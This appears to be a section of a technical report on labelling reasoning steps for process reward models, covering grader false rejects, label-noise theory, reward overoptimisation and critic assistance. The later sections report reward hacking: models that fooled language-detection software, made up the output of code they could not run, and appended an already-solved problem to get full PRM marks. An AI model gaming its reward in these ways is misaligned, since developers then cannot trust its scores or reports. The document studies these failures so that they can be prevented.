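Valid but unfamiliar steps would matter little if models rarely produced them. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models depart from a human proof. Three models wrote their own proofs of all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*, the ancient Greek textbook of geometry and number theory. For each proposition, a model received the statement and the earlier results it could cite, but not the human proof. Claude Opus 4.6 went through the whole book three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each.

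An AI judge compared each proof with the one in Thomas Heath's English translation and put it in one of four categories. A perfect match cited exactly the same earlier results. A granularity difference followed the same path but gave more or less detail. A path difference was a valid argument by another route, and an error was a proof with an identifiable logical defect.

After the model redid its faulty proofs, 4.6% of the Opus proofs matched the human proof perfectly, 68.2% differed in granularity, and 27.2% took a different valid route. Only 7% of Fable 5.1's proofs took a different valid route, compared with 35% of GPT-6 Astra's, so a more capable model does not necessarily depart from the human proof more often.

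Opus took a different route much more often on harder propositions. The share rose from 10% for propositions with the shortest human proofs to 69% for those with the longest, and from 18% to 73% as the human proof cited more results. An annotator who expects the textbook argument would therefore be surprised most often on the hardest material, where she is also least able to check whether a surprising step is an error.

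The models also tended to argue from basic principles. About 40% of Opus's citations were to definitions, postulates and other basic principles, compared with 13% of Heath's. For Proposition 5.18, Heath's proof argues by contradiction from three earlier theorems, while the AI proof works directly from the definition of proportion and cites none of the same results. Annotators can learn to expect this. A model that rebuilds a known result from scratch may seem to have missed the point, but the extra steps can be sound.

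The AI judge wrongly marked three correct proofs of Propositions 9.9 and 9.10 as incorrect. Li and colleagues report that the statements concern only square numbers, but that Heath's proof also covers cubes. The judge treated the missing cube case as a gap, and two human experts overturned its verdict. Because the judge was a language model, the episode is not evidence that people make this mistake, but it does show how comparison with a fuller human proof can make a complete answer look incomplete. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports a related fault in another automatic grader, which was occasionally "overly punitive for unconventional yet correct solutions".

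Only three of the 29 flagged proofs were false alarms, but the study provides much less evidence about errors the judge missed. The two experts, who co-wrote the study, reviewed every flagged proof but only 18 of the 371 proofs then classed as taking a different route. They confirmed all 18, though they found four borderline. The judge's rules also counted any proof with the same citations as Heath's as a perfect match, with no further check of its logic. Some of the remaining proofs may therefore contain errors. The evidence that models often choose other routes is stronger than the evidence that nearly all those routes are valid.

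### False rejects by human graders

The best direct measurement of people rejecting valid arguments comes from school mathematics. Tsamir, Tirosh and colleagues (2009), in *Is This Verbal Justification a Proof?*, gave 50 practising high-school teachers several arguments written in words. One proves that the sum of any five consecutive natural numbers is divisible by 5. It starts from 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. Increasing each number by one adds 5 to the total, so the total stays divisible by 5, and repeating this step covers every later run of five numbers.

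This is a correct induction, but 42% of the teachers rejected it. Most of these took it for a mere example, and the rest thought it covered only some cases. One teacher read "the next five consecutive numbers" as 6 to 10 instead of 2 to 6, and objected that the argument had skipped sums such as 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7. All 50 teachers had already proved the statement correctly themselves, so they knew the mathematics but had trouble recognising it in an unfamiliar form.

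Some teachers rejected an argument because it proved more than it needed to. The counterexample 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 is enough to refute the claim that the sum of any four consecutive numbers is divisible by 4. The argument included this counterexample and then a proof that no such sum is divisible by 4. More than a quarter of the teachers rejected it, and one took the extra work as a sign that the pupil did not understand. Annotators may react the same way to models that explain everything from the basics.

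The teachers' explanations also showed that some had reached the right verdict for the wrong reason. When the task was only to show that some run of five consecutive numbers has a sum divisible by 5, 96% accepted the argument, but only half of them recognised that it was general. Most of the others thought it was a single example, which is enough to prove that statement. Gold questions can overstate annotators' understanding in the same way, unless the programme asks for a short reason on at least some of them.

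These results show that false rejects can be common even on easy mathematics. We cannot use them to estimate the rate in a labelling programme, because the teachers had no screening or training for the task and the correct arguments were all of one type. Research mathematicians seem more dependable on clear-cut cases. *Mathematical Proofs 101* (2018) summarises an eye-tracking study by Inglis and Alcock in which mathematicians identified every argument with a clear mistake, while undergraduates caught about half. The two groups did not differ significantly on arguments of debatable validity.

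Research mathematicians also disagree about some arguments. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) found substantial disagreement among 109 of them about a single argument from undergraduate calculus. Those who rejected the argument were more confident than those who accepted it, so a programme that settles disputes in favour of the more confident annotator may lean towards rejection. In *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, Weber and Czocher (2019) found that 94 mathematicians largely agreed on typical proofs but split over a visual argument and a computer-assisted one. Neither study can be used to count false rejects, because the participants disagreed about what a proof is and there was no independent verdict.

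*The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof* describes interviews in which nine mathematicians judged identical arguments differently depending on whether they believed a colleague or an undergraduate had written them. A programme should therefore hide which model produced a solution, since an annotator who knows that the model is weak may read a strange step as an error.

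### What reference solutions help with and what they distort

A reference solution gives an annotator the key facts and a sense of how much work the problem requires. Most experiments on its effects use model judges, and the results are mixed.

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that a reference solution and marking scheme clearly helped a judge score proofs in detail. Without them, the judge gave weak proofs an average of 1.7 points too many. With them, it also gave strong proofs 0.8 points more than it did without, so the extra material did not simply make it harsher. The material probably helped because a judge without a reference cannot tell how close a partial proof is to complete.

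When judges only had to call a proof correct or incorrect, seeing the official solution made little difference. Dekoninck and colleagues found that GPT-5's accuracy went from 89.3% to 89.0% with the solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 85.4% to 82.7%, and o3's rose from 83.1% to 85.9%, with none of the gains significant. A strong judge may already be able to work out most of what the official solution contains. Human annotators may benefit more, because knowing a correct solution lets them concentrate on the generator's reasoning. The ProcessBench annotators did hesitate when they had no reference solution.

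Resemblance to the reference can also mislead a judge. The grader in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation* sometimes rewarded proofs that followed the structure of the marking scheme even though their central claims were false. A person comparing a proof with the reference could make the same mistake by matching the familiar parts without checking the steps between them.

A grader may also reject a valid step because it follows an unfamiliar route. The grading rules in *RefGrader* (2025), an automated system for competition proofs, allow alternative steps but check that they are structurally equivalent to the reference solution and don't contradict its key facts. Incomplete alternative steps receive no credit. These rules are sensible for catching proofs that stray from the problem, but a new approach may not have a counterpart for each step in the reference.

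Sometimes the material supplied to the judge is wrong. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of grading in university mathematics, includes a problem that asked for a proof that two properties were equivalent, but one did not follow from the other. A solver gave a valid counterexample, and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview took off a tenth of the marks because the question had probably expected a proof. On another problem with a false statement, human graders gave zero to a submission that claimed to prove it, while the model judges did not notice that the statement was false. Annotators should be free to report an error in the problem or the reference.

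These results favour showing the reference only after the annotator has read the solution and recorded a provisional verdict. She may then change her verdict if she writes down why. Finding a sign error with the reference's help is a good reason to change a label, but the reference's use of a different method is not. To measure how the reference affects annotators, a programme can give two groups the same gold questions, including valid solutions that take other routes, and show the reference to only one group. The programme can then weigh any increase in errors caught against any increase in valid solutions rejected.

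### A procedure for an unfamiliar step

An annotator cannot investigate every line in depth, and most lines do not need it. When a step seems doubtful, she can work through the following checks.

1. **Restate the claim.** Write down what the step asserts and which earlier steps it uses, working from the generator's original text.
2. **Ask for the missing lemma.** Write the extra statement that would make the step follow.
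3. **Try small and extreme cases.** Test 0, 1, 2, the empty set, equal values and very large values, as the problem allows.
4. **Seek a counterexample.** Look for a case that meets all the conditions but breaks the claim.
5. **Trace citations.** Confirm that the cited theorem exists, that it has the stated content, and that its conditions hold here.
6. **Choose a label** and give a one-line reason.

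A valid step can look wrong because the reviewer's copy contains an error, so it helps to check the original text. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a reviewer of an AI-written proof in quantum information who reported an error that came from the copy he was reading. Software that extracted the text from a PDF had dropped the bar over a symbol, which turned the probability of failure into the probability of success. The altered formula had a valid counterexample, but the formula in the paper was correct.

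The horse proof fails the second and third checks. Its missing lemma is "the two sets share at least one horse", which is false for a line of two horses, the smallest case to which the step applies. The missing lemma in the irrational-power proof is "every real number is rational or irrational", which has no exceptions, so the annotator can accept the step without knowing anything more about $\sqrt{2}^{\sqrt{2}}$.

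A counterexample to the lemma may not show that the step is wrong, because the annotator wrote the lemma herself and may have made it stronger than the step requires. She should try a weaker lemma before marking the step wrong. Failure to find a counterexample is weak evidence that the step is valid. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every integer n from 0 to 39 but not for n = 40, so an annotator who tested only the first twenty values would find no error in the claim that it is always prime.

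The annotator's final label should be "valid" only if she can explain why the step follows, and "invalid" only if she can name the failing case, the false inference or the condition that does not hold. She should choose "unjustified" if she understands the claim but neither she nor the generator has given an adequate reason for it. If she cannot restate the claim, or cannot assess the theory behind it, she should choose "cannot judge".

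Li and colleagues gave their AI judge a similar burden of proof. It could mark a proof as an error only if it showed an unsupported assertion, a circular citation or an invalid inference, and described the defect in a written record. If the record was unconvincing, the proof passed. Requiring a written defect protects unusual steps well, and a labelling programme should copy it. Passing everything else is riskier, because an annotator who is out of her depth can seldom describe the defect, so her default should be "cannot judge".

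A panel can also leave a solution's correctness undecided. In an evaluation of solutions to research problems, *RMA* (2026) assigned each problem to at least three experts who worked independently. For one batch, it reported a solution as correct or incorrect only if the experts were unanimous, and as inconclusive otherwise.

Restating a claim and tracing its citations work much the same outside mathematics, but counterexamples are rarely as decisive. One contrary case does not show that a legal argument is invalid, because a court may find that it differs from the current case in a way that matters. Annotators will probably label more steps "unjustified", and they will need agreed rules on how much support is enough.

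### How each label should enter training

Valid steps can enter the usual loss with $y_t = 1$ and invalid steps with $y_t = 0$. A valid step should get a 1 even if its level of detail or route is unusual. Tagging these unusual steps would let the programme check later whether the PRM scores them lower than ordinary valid steps.

A "cannot judge" step should contribute nothing to the loss until someone resolves it. If $\ell_t$ is the ordinary loss on step $t$, the programme can give each step a weight $m_t$ and minimise

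$$L = \frac{\sum_t m_t\,\ell_t}{\sum_t m_t}$$

with $m_t = 1$ for a settled step and $m_t = 0$ for one that nobody could judge. Setting $y_t = 0.5$ may look like an honest compromise, but it trains the PRM to predict 0.5 on such steps. The model would then treat the annotator's ignorance as a fact about the mathematics, and a valid advanced technique would keep receiving mediocre scores.

Permanently leaving out steps that annotators cannot judge, as Lightman and colleagues did with unfinished tasks, gives the PRM less guidance on the hardest material. A specialist can supply some of that guidance. If annotators mark 1,000 steps "cannot judge" and a specialist labels a random 200 of them, giving each of the 200 a weight of 5 makes them represent all 1,000. The specialist's mistakes also count five times, so it is worth paying for a second opinion on those 200 steps.

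How to treat an "unjustified" step depends on what the PRM is supposed to predict. If it is supposed to predict whether a step is true, a missing justification doesn't answer that, and the step should have zero weight until someone proves or refutes it. If the developer wants proofs that a reader can check, an unjustified step is a fault, and the PRM should have a separate output for it. Combining both judgments into one score would make it impossible to tell whether a low score meant "false" or "too brief".

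*Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) shows why annotators should record their reason when they label a step. The PRM it describes uses separate labels for mathematical accuracy, consistency with earlier steps and overall correctness. The researchers could convert PRM800K's positive and neutral labels by assuming that those steps contained no error. The negative labels gave too little information about what was wrong, so the researchers had another language model fill in the categories. A one-line reason from the original annotator would have been better evidence.

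Annotators also need a rule for labelling the steps that follow one marked "cannot judge". They can still decide whether the next step follows if the doubtful one is true. Those labels suit a PRM that predicts whether each step is correct given that the earlier ones were. If a specialist later finds the doubtful step invalid, the programme should remove the labels that depended on it. Uesato and colleagues' scheme instead marks every step from the first major mistake onwards as incorrect, so wrongly rejecting step 3 of a sound ten-step solution would put eight wrong labels into the training data.

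## Working out what wrong labels do to a reward model

Even with a good labelling rule, some labels will be wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of imperfect graders and repeats an earlier estimate that about 20% of PRM800K's labels are wrong. The harm depends on where the mistakes fall as well as how many there are. A PRM can still learn to rank steps correctly if the mistakes are spread evenly across steps, but it can learn to score errors above valid reasoning if most of them fall on one kind of step.

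### Mistakes that fall evenly

Let η be the probability that a step is valid given the features a PRM uses to score it, which is the share of valid steps among all steps with those features. Let α be the false-reject rate and β the false-accept rate.

A step can get an "accept" label in two ways. It may be valid and the annotator recognises this, which has probability (1 − α)η, or it may be invalid and she misses the error, which has probability β(1 − η). Together these give

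$$P(\text{accept}) = (1-\alpha)\eta + \beta(1-\eta) = \beta + (1-\alpha-\beta)\,\eta$$

Suppose α is 0.2 and β is 0.3. Steps with η = 0.9 are accepted 75% of the time, and steps with η = 0.6 are accepted 60% of the time. The gap has halved, from 0.3 to 0.15, but the order is the same. A PRM trained on these labels learns the acceptance rate, so with enough data it will rank steps correctly. This works whenever α and β are the same for every step and sum to less than 1. If they sum to 1, every step has the same chance of acceptance and the labels carry no information. If they sum to more than 1, the order reverses.

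Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues developed the theory for this case in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013). They assume that each label flips independently, with a probability that depends only on whether the true label is positive or negative. The best classifier for the noisy labels then differs from the best one for clean labels only in its cut-off. In the example above, a step with a 50% chance of being valid is accepted 55% of the time, so the cut-off should be 0.55. A developer who kept it at 0.5 would pass any step with η above 0.4.

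Noise of this kind therefore sets no strict ceiling on a reward model, but training requires more labels. In Natarajan and colleagues' bounds, the error due to limited data grows in proportion to 1/(1 − α − β). That error usually shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of labels, so if 1 − α − β halves, it takes about four times as many labels to keep the error the same.

### Mistakes that depend on the kind of step

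Now suppose annotators accept 40% of valid steps that use an unfamiliar technique and 50% of invalid steps that look plausible. A PRM that distinguishes these two kinds of step and fits its labels perfectly will score the valid steps at 0.4 and the invalid ones at 0.5. More labels from these annotators would only reinforce this incorrect ranking.

Taking a majority vote doesn't help either. If three annotators judge each step independently, the chance that at least two accept an unfamiliar valid step is

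$$3(0.4)^2(0.6) + (0.4)^3 \approx 0.35$$

Plausible invalid steps still pass 50% of the time, so the vote widens their lead over unfamiliar valid steps. With eleven annotators, only about 25% of the unfamiliar valid steps would pass. If the annotators always agreed with each other, that share would stay at 40%, which is still too low.

A programme could easily overlook this problem, because its overall error rates may look healthy. Here is an invented sample of 1,000 steps:

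| Kind of step | Number | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, valid | 850 | 97% |
| Unfamiliar, valid | 50 | 40% |
| Obviously invalid | 60 | 5% |
| Plausible but invalid | 40 | 50% |

Overall, annotators wrongly reject about 6% of valid steps and accept 23% of invalid ones. Those rates sum to far less than 1, and 92% of the labels are correct. A PRM trained on them would do well on ordinary steps but still rank plausible errors above unfamiliar valid steps. The people running the programme would notice this only if they measured acceptance separately for each kind of step.

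Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, worked out what a model can still learn when error rates vary from item to item. If annotators are equally likely to err on an item whether its true label is positive or negative, and err less than half the time, a cut-off of 0.5 still classifies items correctly, but the ranking can change. Suppose annotators err 40% of the time on steps with a 90% chance of being correct, and 5% of the time on steps with a 70% chance. They accept 58% of the first group and 68% of the second. Both rates are above 50%, as they should be, but the steps less likely to be correct are ranked higher.

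Menon and colleagues also found conditions under which wrong labels leave the ranking intact. The main condition is that mistakes are most common on inherently uncertain items, with η near 0.5, and become rarer as η approaches 0 or 1. They used handwritten sixes and sevens to test a learning method suited to such noise, flipping labels more often for digits that were easy to confuse. With about 30% of the training labels flipped, the method still classified about 96% of the test digits correctly.

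They consider this a reasonable model of human annotation. It probably suits annotators who are hurried or tired, but it is much less suited to those who are out of their depth. A specialist may be certain that a step is valid, so η is close to 1, while ordinary annotators reject it more often than any other step. Their mistakes would then be most common where the ranking result requires them to be rare.

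Some evidence from model judges suggests that error rates depend heavily on difficulty. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that, without reference solutions, wrongly rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. A single α would describe this judge poorly, though human annotators' error rates may vary less with difficulty.

### Why a better generator makes rejections less reliable

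The value of a negative label also depends on how many steps are wrong. Suppose an annotator catches 70% of invalid steps and wrongly rejects 5% of valid ones, and she labels 10,000 steps from each of two generators.

| | Weaker generator | Stronger generator |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid steps | 3,000 (30%) | 200 (2%) |
| Invalid steps she rejects | 2,100 | 140 |
| Valid steps she rejects | 350 | 490 |
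| Share of her rejections that are right | 86% | 22% |
| Share of all her labels that are right | 87.5% | 94.5% |

The annotator is just as good as before, and her overall accuracy has gone up, but nearly four out of five of her negative labels are now wrong.

If her mistakes are random, the PRM can still learn the right ranking, because α and β have not changed. But it has far fewer real errors to learn from, and they are mixed with 490 false alarms. If those false alarms cluster on unfamiliar techniques, the PRM may learn to detect steps the annotator finds strange more than steps that are wrong.

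In practice the annotator may also miss more errors, because a stronger generator's mistakes are likely to be subtler. Gupta and Joshi report that as the generator got stronger, the model judge that rejected so many correct answers to hard problems went from rejecting 68% of wrong answers to rejecting 17%. If the annotator's detection rate also dropped to 17%, she would catch 34 of the 200 invalid steps and still reject 490 valid ones, so only about 6% of her rejections would be right.

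A programme can ask another annotator to confirm each rejection. If the two work independently and have the same error rates, both will reject 98 of the 200 invalid steps and about 25 of the valid ones, which raises the share of rejections that are correct to 80%. But the second annotator will accept 42 of the 140 errors the first one caught, and these disputed steps should go to a specialist instead of entering the data as valid.

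Another approach is to label steps that are more likely to be wrong, as Lightman and colleagues did for PRM800K. They used known final answers to select the steps, so the method is of little use for proofs or most reasoning outside mathematics.

### How small error rates add up

An annotator who wrongly rejects 5% of valid steps may seem reliable, but a solution of 20 valid steps gives her 20 chances to make that mistake. If her mistakes are independent, the probability that she accepts every step is

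$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

Only 13% of valid 40-step solutions would get through. To let 90% of valid 20-step solutions through, she would have to cut her false-reject rate to about 0.5%.

Short solutions have an advantage here even when they are wrong. If the same annotator misses 30% of invalid steps, a three-step solution with one error has a 27% chance of passing (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.30), about twice that of the flawless 40-step solution.

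A PRM can have this problem even if it ranks every step correctly. After training on this annotator's labels, it would score a clearly valid step at 0.95 and a clearly invalid one at 0.30. If the developer multiplies the step scores, as Lightman and colleagues did, the flawless 40-step solution gets 0.13 and the flawed three-step solution gets 0.27.

There are two simple ways to avoid this. A developer can score each solution by its lowest step, which gives 0.95 and 0.30. Or, if α and β are known and roughly constant, the developer can convert each step score $r$ back into an estimate of η before multiplying:

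$$\eta = \frac{r - \beta}{1-\alpha-\beta}$$

With α = 0.05 and β = 0.30, scores of 0.95 and 0.30 become 1 and 0, and the longer solution comes out ahead.

False rejects also leave the PRM with fewer labels for later steps if annotators stop at the first negative label, as they did in the main phase of PRM800K. At a 5% false-reject rate, an annotator would reach the last step of a valid 20-step solution only 38% of the time.

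### What happens when a developer picks the best of many solutions

When a developer uses a PRM to choose among solutions, its rarest mistakes can become the most important. Suppose 1% of a generator's solutions contain an error that the PRM scores above any sound argument. Among 100 solutions, there is a 63% chance that at least one contains such an error, in which case the PRM will pick a flawed solution. Among 500, the chance is over 99%. A test of the PRM on a few hundred ordinary solutions might barely detect the flaw.

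Not every PRM has such a flaw. The one Lightman and colleagues trained still beat a majority vote when choosing from 1,860 solutions. But the danger is general and is called overoptimisation, which means raising a reward model's score until the quality it is supposed to measure starts to fall.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied it by letting a "gold" reward model stand in for human judgment. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the gold model's preferences, optimised responses against a proxy, and tracked what happened to the gold score. For best-of-N selection, the gold score followed the curve

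$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

where $d$ measures how far selection has moved the responses away from the generator's usual output, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The gold score rises at first, peaks at $d = a/2b$, and then falls even though the proxy score keeps rising. The constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy. Larger generators gained less from optimisation but overoptimised by about the same amount.

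The proxies in this experiment were trained on preferences that were correct by definition, since the gold model was the standard. Overoptimisation can therefore happen without any annotator error. Wrong labels can make it worse, but a rising reward with falling accuracy does not prove that the annotators are to blame.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) repeats this kind of experiment with newer models and adds noise to some of the preferences. The gold model had 70 billion parameters and the proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion. As the training data increased from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a curve based on the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons fitted the results well, with or without noise. That quantity grows by only about 40% when the data grows 500-fold, so collecting more labels improves the result slowly.

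### Reinforcement learning with random mistakes

A developer can also use the grader's verdicts to train the generator. In the usual method, the generator writes several solutions to a problem, the grader scores them, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Most experiments on wrong rewards use a program that checks answers or runs code, because researchers can add mistakes deliberately and still know the true result. These experiments test rewards for whole solutions, so they are only indirect evidence about step labels.

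In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) show that the factor 1 − α − β from the start of this section, which they call J, also governs this kind of training. In their theory, accuracy improves if J is positive, drifts if J is zero, and declines if J is negative.

They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on about 10,000 Python problems. They flipped the true verdicts at random and ran each setting five times. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the test problems on its first attempt.

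| False-accept rate | False-reject rate | J | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The model learned something even when the grader rejected 70% of its correct programs. Rad and colleagues argue that random grading mistakes slow learning without changing the final result. But they trained for only two passes through the data, so the experiment can't show whether the runs with grading mistakes would have caught up. Their theory does predict a lasting loss when developers add a common penalty for moving too far from the original model.

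False accepts did more damage than false rejects at the same J, and Rad and colleagues call them especially dangerous. Their equations suggest that this depends on how good the generator is. The advantage of a correct solution over an incorrect one is J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. When only 12.8% of solutions are correct, a grader that wrongly rejects 70% of them gives few rewards, so σ is about 0.19. A grader that wrongly accepts 70% of incorrect solutions rewards most attempts, and σ is about 0.44, which makes the training signal less than half as strong. If 90% of solutions were correct, the same calculation would give a stronger signal with false accepts, so random false rejects could do more damage when the generator is strong.

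Other experiments suggest that training can tolerate a lot of noise, though how much varies widely between models. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. With correct rewards it reached 75.85%. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped only 30%.

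Some of the scores may also be unreliable. Random rewards raised a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Given the first 60% of each problem, that model could reproduce the rest for over half of them, which suggests that it had seen the test before. Researchers still disagree about why random rewards helped, but a higher score on MATH-500 is weak evidence that a model learned from its labels.

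*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) challenges the optimistic results more directly. Zhu and Kang found that data which earlier researchers had treated as entirely wrong included correct labels. After they removed the correct labels, models trained on wrong answers did 8–10% worse on mathematics than models trained on clean data. Real mistakes by human annotators reduced accuracy by 5–12% on a task where a model turns questions into database queries. This is the most relevant result here for a labelling programme, because people made the mistakes during ordinary work.

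### Mistakes a generator can learn to exploit

Random grading mistakes have no pattern for a generator to learn. If the grader always makes the same mistake, training can teach the generator to trigger it or to avoid it.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compares these cases in a controlled experiment. The researchers trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With correct grading, the models improved from about 20% to about 90%. The researchers then built specific mistakes into the grader.

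Consistent false rejects mostly delayed learning. When the grader rejected correct answers in a common format, the models stopped using that format and then improved normally. Even a grader that rejected every answer in English did not stop them from learning. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other learned to fool the language-detection software.

Consistent false accepts did more lasting damage. A grader that accepted merely close answers was soon accepting nearly all the wrong ones, and the models stopped improving. When the grader instead accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", one model's accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, according to Gupta and Joshi. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%.

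The two words had different effects because they came with different behaviour. Responses that began with "Certainly" mostly contained sound arithmetic. When the model used the word "python", it wrote code that it could not run and then made up the output. Egashira and colleagues checked whether, before training, responses with a given phrase were better or worse than average. Rewarding a common phrase tended to cause a collapse if the phrase went with bad answers and a plateau if it went with good ones.

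The grader's initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. A grader that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer mistakes at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but it led to worse results. Using a correct grader on every tenth training step largely repaired the plateaus, but the researchers had to use it on every second step to prevent a collapse.

These were simple sums with planted mistakes, so the numbers will not carry over to human labels, but the pattern suggests what annotators' blind spots might do. If annotators reject a valid technique, the generator may learn to avoid it and look for another way to solve the problem. This only delays the generator if another way exists, but if none does, it limits what the generator can learn to solve. Egashira and colleagues note that when a grader rejects everything in some domain, the model has nothing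 to learn from in that domain. If annotators accept a type of plausible error, the generator may learn to produce more of it.

### When the reward comes from a process reward model

Generators also exploit PRMs. In *ScalePRM* (2025), a generator trained against PRMs reached a perfect reward within 50 to 100 training steps while failing the problems. It attempted the given problem, then added a different one that was already solved, and the PRM gave the whole response full marks. The researchers had to require exactly one answer with nothing after it. Almost any annotator would have noticed the added problem, so this exploit shows a weakness of the PRM rather than the human ceiling.

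Gupta and Joshi report similar failures. In one experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.11% to 31.16% when it was trained on the scores of a process reward model (PRM). In another, rewording the responses removed 43% of the gain in reward, so much of the apparent improvement came from style.

According to *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), some generators pad their solutions with correct but unnecessary steps and others write very few steps, but neither group gets more answers right. The way a developer combines step scores could explain both patterns, since adding the scores rewards extra steps and multiplying them rewards short solutions. The survey lists a method that relies on the lowest step score as one way to reduce this exploitation.

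### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows α and β can adjust the rewards during training. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, tested two such corrections, and both improved results with artificial and real grader mistakes. The more stable one needs only the false-reject rate, which they estimated during training by having another model recheck some rejected answers. Gupta and Joshi put the gain at 1.2 to 2.8 points with real graders. They also report that this correction failed when the wrong labels followed the generator's own mistakes, even when it used the true error rates.

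The table of 1,000 steps shows why overall error rates are not enough to correct the PRM's scores. Applying the overall rates of 6% and 23% lowers the score for unfamiliar valid steps from 0.40 to 0.24 and the score for plausible invalid steps from 0.50 to 0.38, so the invalid steps still score higher. To reverse the order, the programme needs correct labels for some steps of both kinds, which its annotators cannot supply without help.

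## Giving annotators help with steps they cannot judge alone

Annotators usually get help from another language model. The model can criticise a step, summarise the whole proof, split a dense step into smaller ones, argue for and against a verdict, or criticise an earlier critique. Each kind of help gives the annotator something easier to judge than the original step, but it also takes time, and she may adopt its mistakes.

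### Critiques of a step

A critic model reads the problem and the solution, picks out a doubtful step and explains what is wrong with it. The annotator then decides whether the objection is right, so she doesn't have to find the error herself. In the false proof about horses, an annotator working alone has to think of checking a line of two horses, but if a critique includes that case, she can confirm the error in seconds.

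Researchers at OpenAI ran two early tests of this idea. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) asked people to look for flaws in written summaries. People found about 50% more flaws when they had a model's critiques. What counts as a flaw is partly a matter of opinion, so it is hard to say how many of the extra flaws were real.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, studied computer code, where errors are more definite. Their critic, CriticGPT, caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the code. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors who worked with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues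 (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, call such results promising but mixed, because the contractors did not help the team exceed the critic's own performance.

Suppose a labelling programme has an annotator check only the steps that a critic objects to. Of 1,000 steps, 20 are invalid, and the critic objects to 16 of those and to 49 valid steps. At ten minutes each, the annotator can check the 65 objections in about 11 hours, while reading every step would take her 167. If she believes a quarter of the false objections, about 12 valid steps get negative labels alongside the 16 invalid ones. The critic also missed four invalid steps, which nobody will find unless someone reads a sample of the steps it did not object to.

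### Summaries of a proof

In 2026 the Ramanujan Challenge tested summaries on research mathematics. Its organisers published ten problems in number theory. They had already proved eight privately, and the other two were open conjectures. They received 228 submissions containing 4,802 pages of proofs and more than a million lines of code. In *Ramanujan Challenge Results*, Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) describe how they graded the submissions.

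One AI agent read only the written proof and another read only the code, so that neither would carry over ideas from the other. Each wrote a summary and a list of problems, and a third agent compared the two reports. Mathematicians then read the proofs and the non-Lean code in full, using the AI reports as a cross-check. The summaries alone used about 440 million tokens.

Every mathematician had access to the reports, so the evaluation cannot show whether the reports improved human verdicts. Sorani and colleagues did compare AI graders' verdicts, with and without similar reports, to the human verdicts on a scale of "correct", "partial" and "major issues". In the table, a false accept is a verdict of "correct" on work that the human graded lower, and "too strict" means that the AI grader chose a lower grade than the human. The figures are shares of all verdicts, first without the reports and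 then with them. The first two rows pool Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna.

| Grader and material | False accepts | Too strict | Agreement with human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models, proofs | 7.1% → 4.9% | 13.9% → 18.0% | 66.2% → 63.3% |
| Three models, code | 23.6% → 11.7% | 8.3% → 10.8% | 54.2% → 63.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, proofs | 23.4% → 5.8% | 2.9% → 15.4% | 65.7% → 66.4% |
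| Claude Opus 5, code | 38.3% → 3.3% | 4.2% → 29.2% | 45.8% → 58.3% |

GPT-6 Luna's false accepts on proofs fell by a factor of 2.5, the largest drop among the three pooled models. On code, the three models' false accepts fell by factors of 1.5 to 3.

The reports made every grader stricter. On code, this mostly corrected the graders' tendency to accept too much, but on proofs they lost about as many correct verdicts as they gained. The instructions may be partly responsible, since only the agent that reviewed code was told to say plainly if it found no deficiency. They cannot be the whole explanation, because Claude Opus 5 also became much stricter on code.

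The agreement figures also need caution because the mathematicians had read AI reports on the same submissions, so a mistaken objection could have influenced both the human and the AI grader. The effect may be small, since similar summaries did not detectably move judges towards the model's verdicts in the Open Proof Corpus. But only one person evaluated each proof or piece of code, so nobody can tell how often the human verdict was wrong.

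### Smaller steps

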